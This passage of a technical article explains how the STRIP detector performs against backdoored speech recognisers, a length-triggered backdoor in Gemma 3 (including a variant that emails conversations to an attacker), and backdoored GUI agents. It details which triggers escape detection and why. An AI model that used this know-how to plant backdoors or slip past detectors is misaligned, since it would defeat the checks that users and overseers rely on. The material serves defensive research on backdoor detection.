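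A score averaged over the whole transcript would have the same weakness as the image score in segmentation, since one altered word in 20 would hardly change it. A version of STRIP that scored each word separately would avoid this, but it would have to distinguish trigger words from ordinary words, which can also have very low entropy. A recogniser predicts each word partly from the words before it, so after "thank" it may give "you" a probability close to 1 even if the sound is unclear. Mixing in a second voice can also add or remove words, so the defender would have to work out which word in each blend corresponds to the suspect word.

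Apart from the difficulties in adapting the score, the trigger may not survive the blend. Nafez and colleagues use a noise trigger at least 22 decibels below the speech it covers, so it has less than 1/150 of the speech's power. An overlay as loud as the original recording would be equally far above the noise. The model has learned to detect the noise beneath one voice and may miss it when a second voice is added.

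A runtime detector that worked would be valuable here, because repairing the model makes it less accurate. Nafez and colleagues adapted four methods that try to prevent or remove a backdoor by changing the training or the finished model. Together, the methods cut the attack's average success rate from 89.3% to 29.1%, but raised the word error rate on clean recordings from 21.5% to 45.0%.

### A trigger that consists of length

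In *MetaBackdoor*, the trigger is the length of the input, so a triggered text can consist entirely of ordinary words. The attack works because a language model receives each token's position as well as its identity. If the poisoned training examples are all long and have the attacker's label, the model learns to give that label to long inputs.

The researchers tested STRIP on a version of the four-billion-parameter language model Gemma 3 with a backdoor that activates when the input has 90 tokens or more. The backdoor makes the model choose the topic "World" for news articles. For each input, they made 15 blends by adding a random clean text of about 60 tokens, and they computed the entropy of the model's first generated token. They repeated the test on a model without a backdoor. Each row of the table is an average over 50 inputs, and the values in the second column are those in the first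 plus 60 tokens.

| Length of the input (tokens) | Approximate length of the blends | Entropy, clean model | Entropy, backdoored model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25–34 | 85–94 | 0.98 | 1.04 |
| 35–44 | 95–104 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| 45–54 | 105–114 | 0.87 | 0.42 |
| 55–64 | 115–124 | 0.84 | 0.12 |
| 65–70 | 125–130 | 0.79 | 0.01 |

An input of 25 tokens grows to about 85, still below the limit, so the backdoor does not activate and the two models behave alike. An input of 70 tokens grows to about 130, so the backdoor activates on every blend and the entropy falls almost to zero.

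The change is more gradual than the lengths alone would predict. Blends of inputs with 35 to 44 tokens should mostly be past the limit, yet their entropy is only slightly lower than the clean model's. The added texts vary in length, so some of these blends may still be too short. The backdoor also has no sharp boundary, because the model represents neighbouring positions similarly.

STRIP usually relies on the input already carrying the trigger, and blending tests whether the trigger keeps working. Here none of the inputs carried it, since the longest had 70 tokens, and the text added by blending supplied it. The low entropy therefore shows that the model has a backdoor, but not whether the input carried the trigger, so flagging these inputs would be a false alarm. A text of 100 tokens, which does activate the backdoor, would grow to about 160 and presumably also have an entropy close to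 zero, so STRIP could not distinguish it from a harmless text of 70.

Setting the threshold from clean inputs would not solve this. If those inputs are mostly 65 to 70 tokens long, their scores will be around 0.01, so the threshold would be even lower and no input would stand out. The defender also has no clean model for comparison, but could sort the clean texts by length and compare their scores within the one available model. In the clean model, entropy falls only from 0.98 to 0.79, while in the backdoored one it collapses. The researchers recommend a similar check, using texts of similar meaning but different lengths.

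Other length triggers would escape detection in the opposite way. If the backdoor activates only at exactly 90 tokens, adding 60 to a triggered input takes it to 150 and turns the backdoor off, so the input should score like a clean one. The same would happen if the backdoor activated over any range narrower than about 60 tokens. The researchers point out this overshoot but don't measure it.

These problems come from adding text. Gao and colleagues' text version of STRIP replaces words instead, so each blend stays about as long as the input. A triggered text of 100 tokens would usually remain above the limit, and a harmless one of 70 would remain below it. STRIP's principle might therefore work quite well for a backdoor that activates above a certain length, even though replacing words can delete a trigger word. A trigger that requires an exact length could still easily be lost, because the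 new words may split into a different number of tokens.

Scoring the first token's entropy is reasonable when the answer is a topic, but less so when the model writes freely. In another version of the attack, once the conversation is long enough, the model replies normally and then issues a command that emails the conversation to the attacker. The first token is part of the normal reply, so its entropy might not change even if every blend activates the backdoor.

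*MetaBackdoor* argues that existing defences miss its attack because they weren't designed to look for length, but it doesn't claim that the attack is undetectable.

### Agents that operate a screen

A GUI agent receives a screenshot and an instruction and chooses the next action, such as a click at a given point. Kou and colleagues planted five backdoors in copies of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that processes images and text, and used STRIP as a baseline for their own detector, IDEA. They averaged each screenshot separately with ten clean ones and computed the entropy over the first tokens of nine action types for each blend. The score therefore reflects uncertainty about the type of action, such as clicking or typing, but not about where to click.

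They set the threshold by split-conformal calibration. This method uses clean inputs that played no part in building the detector, which is what "split" refers to. The defender scores n such inputs so that a higher score is more suspicious, sorts the scores from lowest to highest and chooses a target false rejection rate (FRR), α. The threshold is the score with rank

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. The detector flags an input only if its score is above the threshold. With 1,000 clean steps and a target of 1%, 1,001 × 0.99 is 990.99, so the threshold is the 991st score. For STRIP, whose suspicious inputs have low entropy, Kou and colleagues reverse the sign of the score, and the 991st score is then the tenth-lowest entropy.

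A new clean step of the same kind is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the ranking. Only the ten most suspicious places raise an alarm, so the chance of a false alarm is 10/1,001, just under 1%, and ties can only lower that chance. In practice this is almost the same rule Gao and colleagues used for text and audio, but it has a guarantee for any number of samples and any distribution of scores. With fewer than 99 clean samples and a target of 1%, k is larger than n, and the detector raises no alarms. The guarantee holds only on average, so a particular threshold can have a true FRR above 1%.

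Kou and colleagues then ran STRIP on another 1,000 clean steps and 1,000 triggered steps for each backdoor:

| Trigger | What the agent does | Triggered steps caught | Clean steps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icon in the bottom-right corner | Clicks a fixed point | 93.7% | 1.1% |
| Icon at a random position | Clicks the icon | 16.9% | 0.4% |
| Faint icons tiled over the whole screen | Carries out the attacker's action | 5.8% | 0.9% |
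| Pop-up banner | Clicks the banner | 3.1% | 0.2% |
| The same icon as in the first row | Types the attacker's text | 0% | 0.5% |

The first and last rows are the most informative pair because they use the same icon and differ only in the agent's response. STRIP caught nearly all the triggered steps in one case and none in the other, so the trigger's appearance can't explain the difference.

The way the score treats actions may partly explain this. Averaging may weaken the icon so much that the agent's predictions are split between the attacker's action and an ordinary click. The entropy then stays low if the attacker also wants a click, because both actions are the same type, but rises if the attacker wants the agent to type. This can't be the full explanation, since STRIP also missed most of the steps in which the agent clicked on a banner or a moving icon. The five backdoors are in separately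 trained models, and some may be less affected by blending than others.

Detection rates at the strict threshold also understate how well STRIP's score separates triggered inputs from clean ones. For the icon at a random position, the AUROC was 86.8%, so a defender who accepted more false alarms would catch more of these attacks. For the faint icons, the AUROC was 68.6%, so accepting more false alarms would help much less.

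Failed attacks account for few of the misses. Kou and colleagues count every triggered step, including those where the agent didn't do what the attacker wanted. By their strictest measure, attacks failed on 14.2% of the triggered steps for the typing backdoor and 9.2% for the icon at a random position.

Some of the triggers that STRIP missed left a clear sign in the agent's internal state before any blending. In a separate test, Kou and colleagues measured how far this state was from its usual range on the original screenshot. With a target of 1% false alarms, this simple check caught 99.9% of the successful attacks with the banner and all of those with the typing backdoor. However, it needs access to the model's internals.

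For faint triggers, STRIP's principle itself is more likely to be at fault. The tiled icons have an opacity of 15%, which averaging cuts to 7.5%. In the same study, Kou and colleagues trained another agent to respond to a faint noise pattern over the whole screen. At first they forgot to resize the screenshots as they had during training, and the trigger worked on none of 1,000 steps. It worked on 989 once they restored the resizing. Averaging with another screenshot also changes the pixels, so it could well disable a trigger like this one.

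Kou and colleagues tried only one configuration of STRIP, with ten blends and equal weights. A lighter overlay might have left more of the triggers working. A score that included the click position would have covered what four of the five backdoors change.
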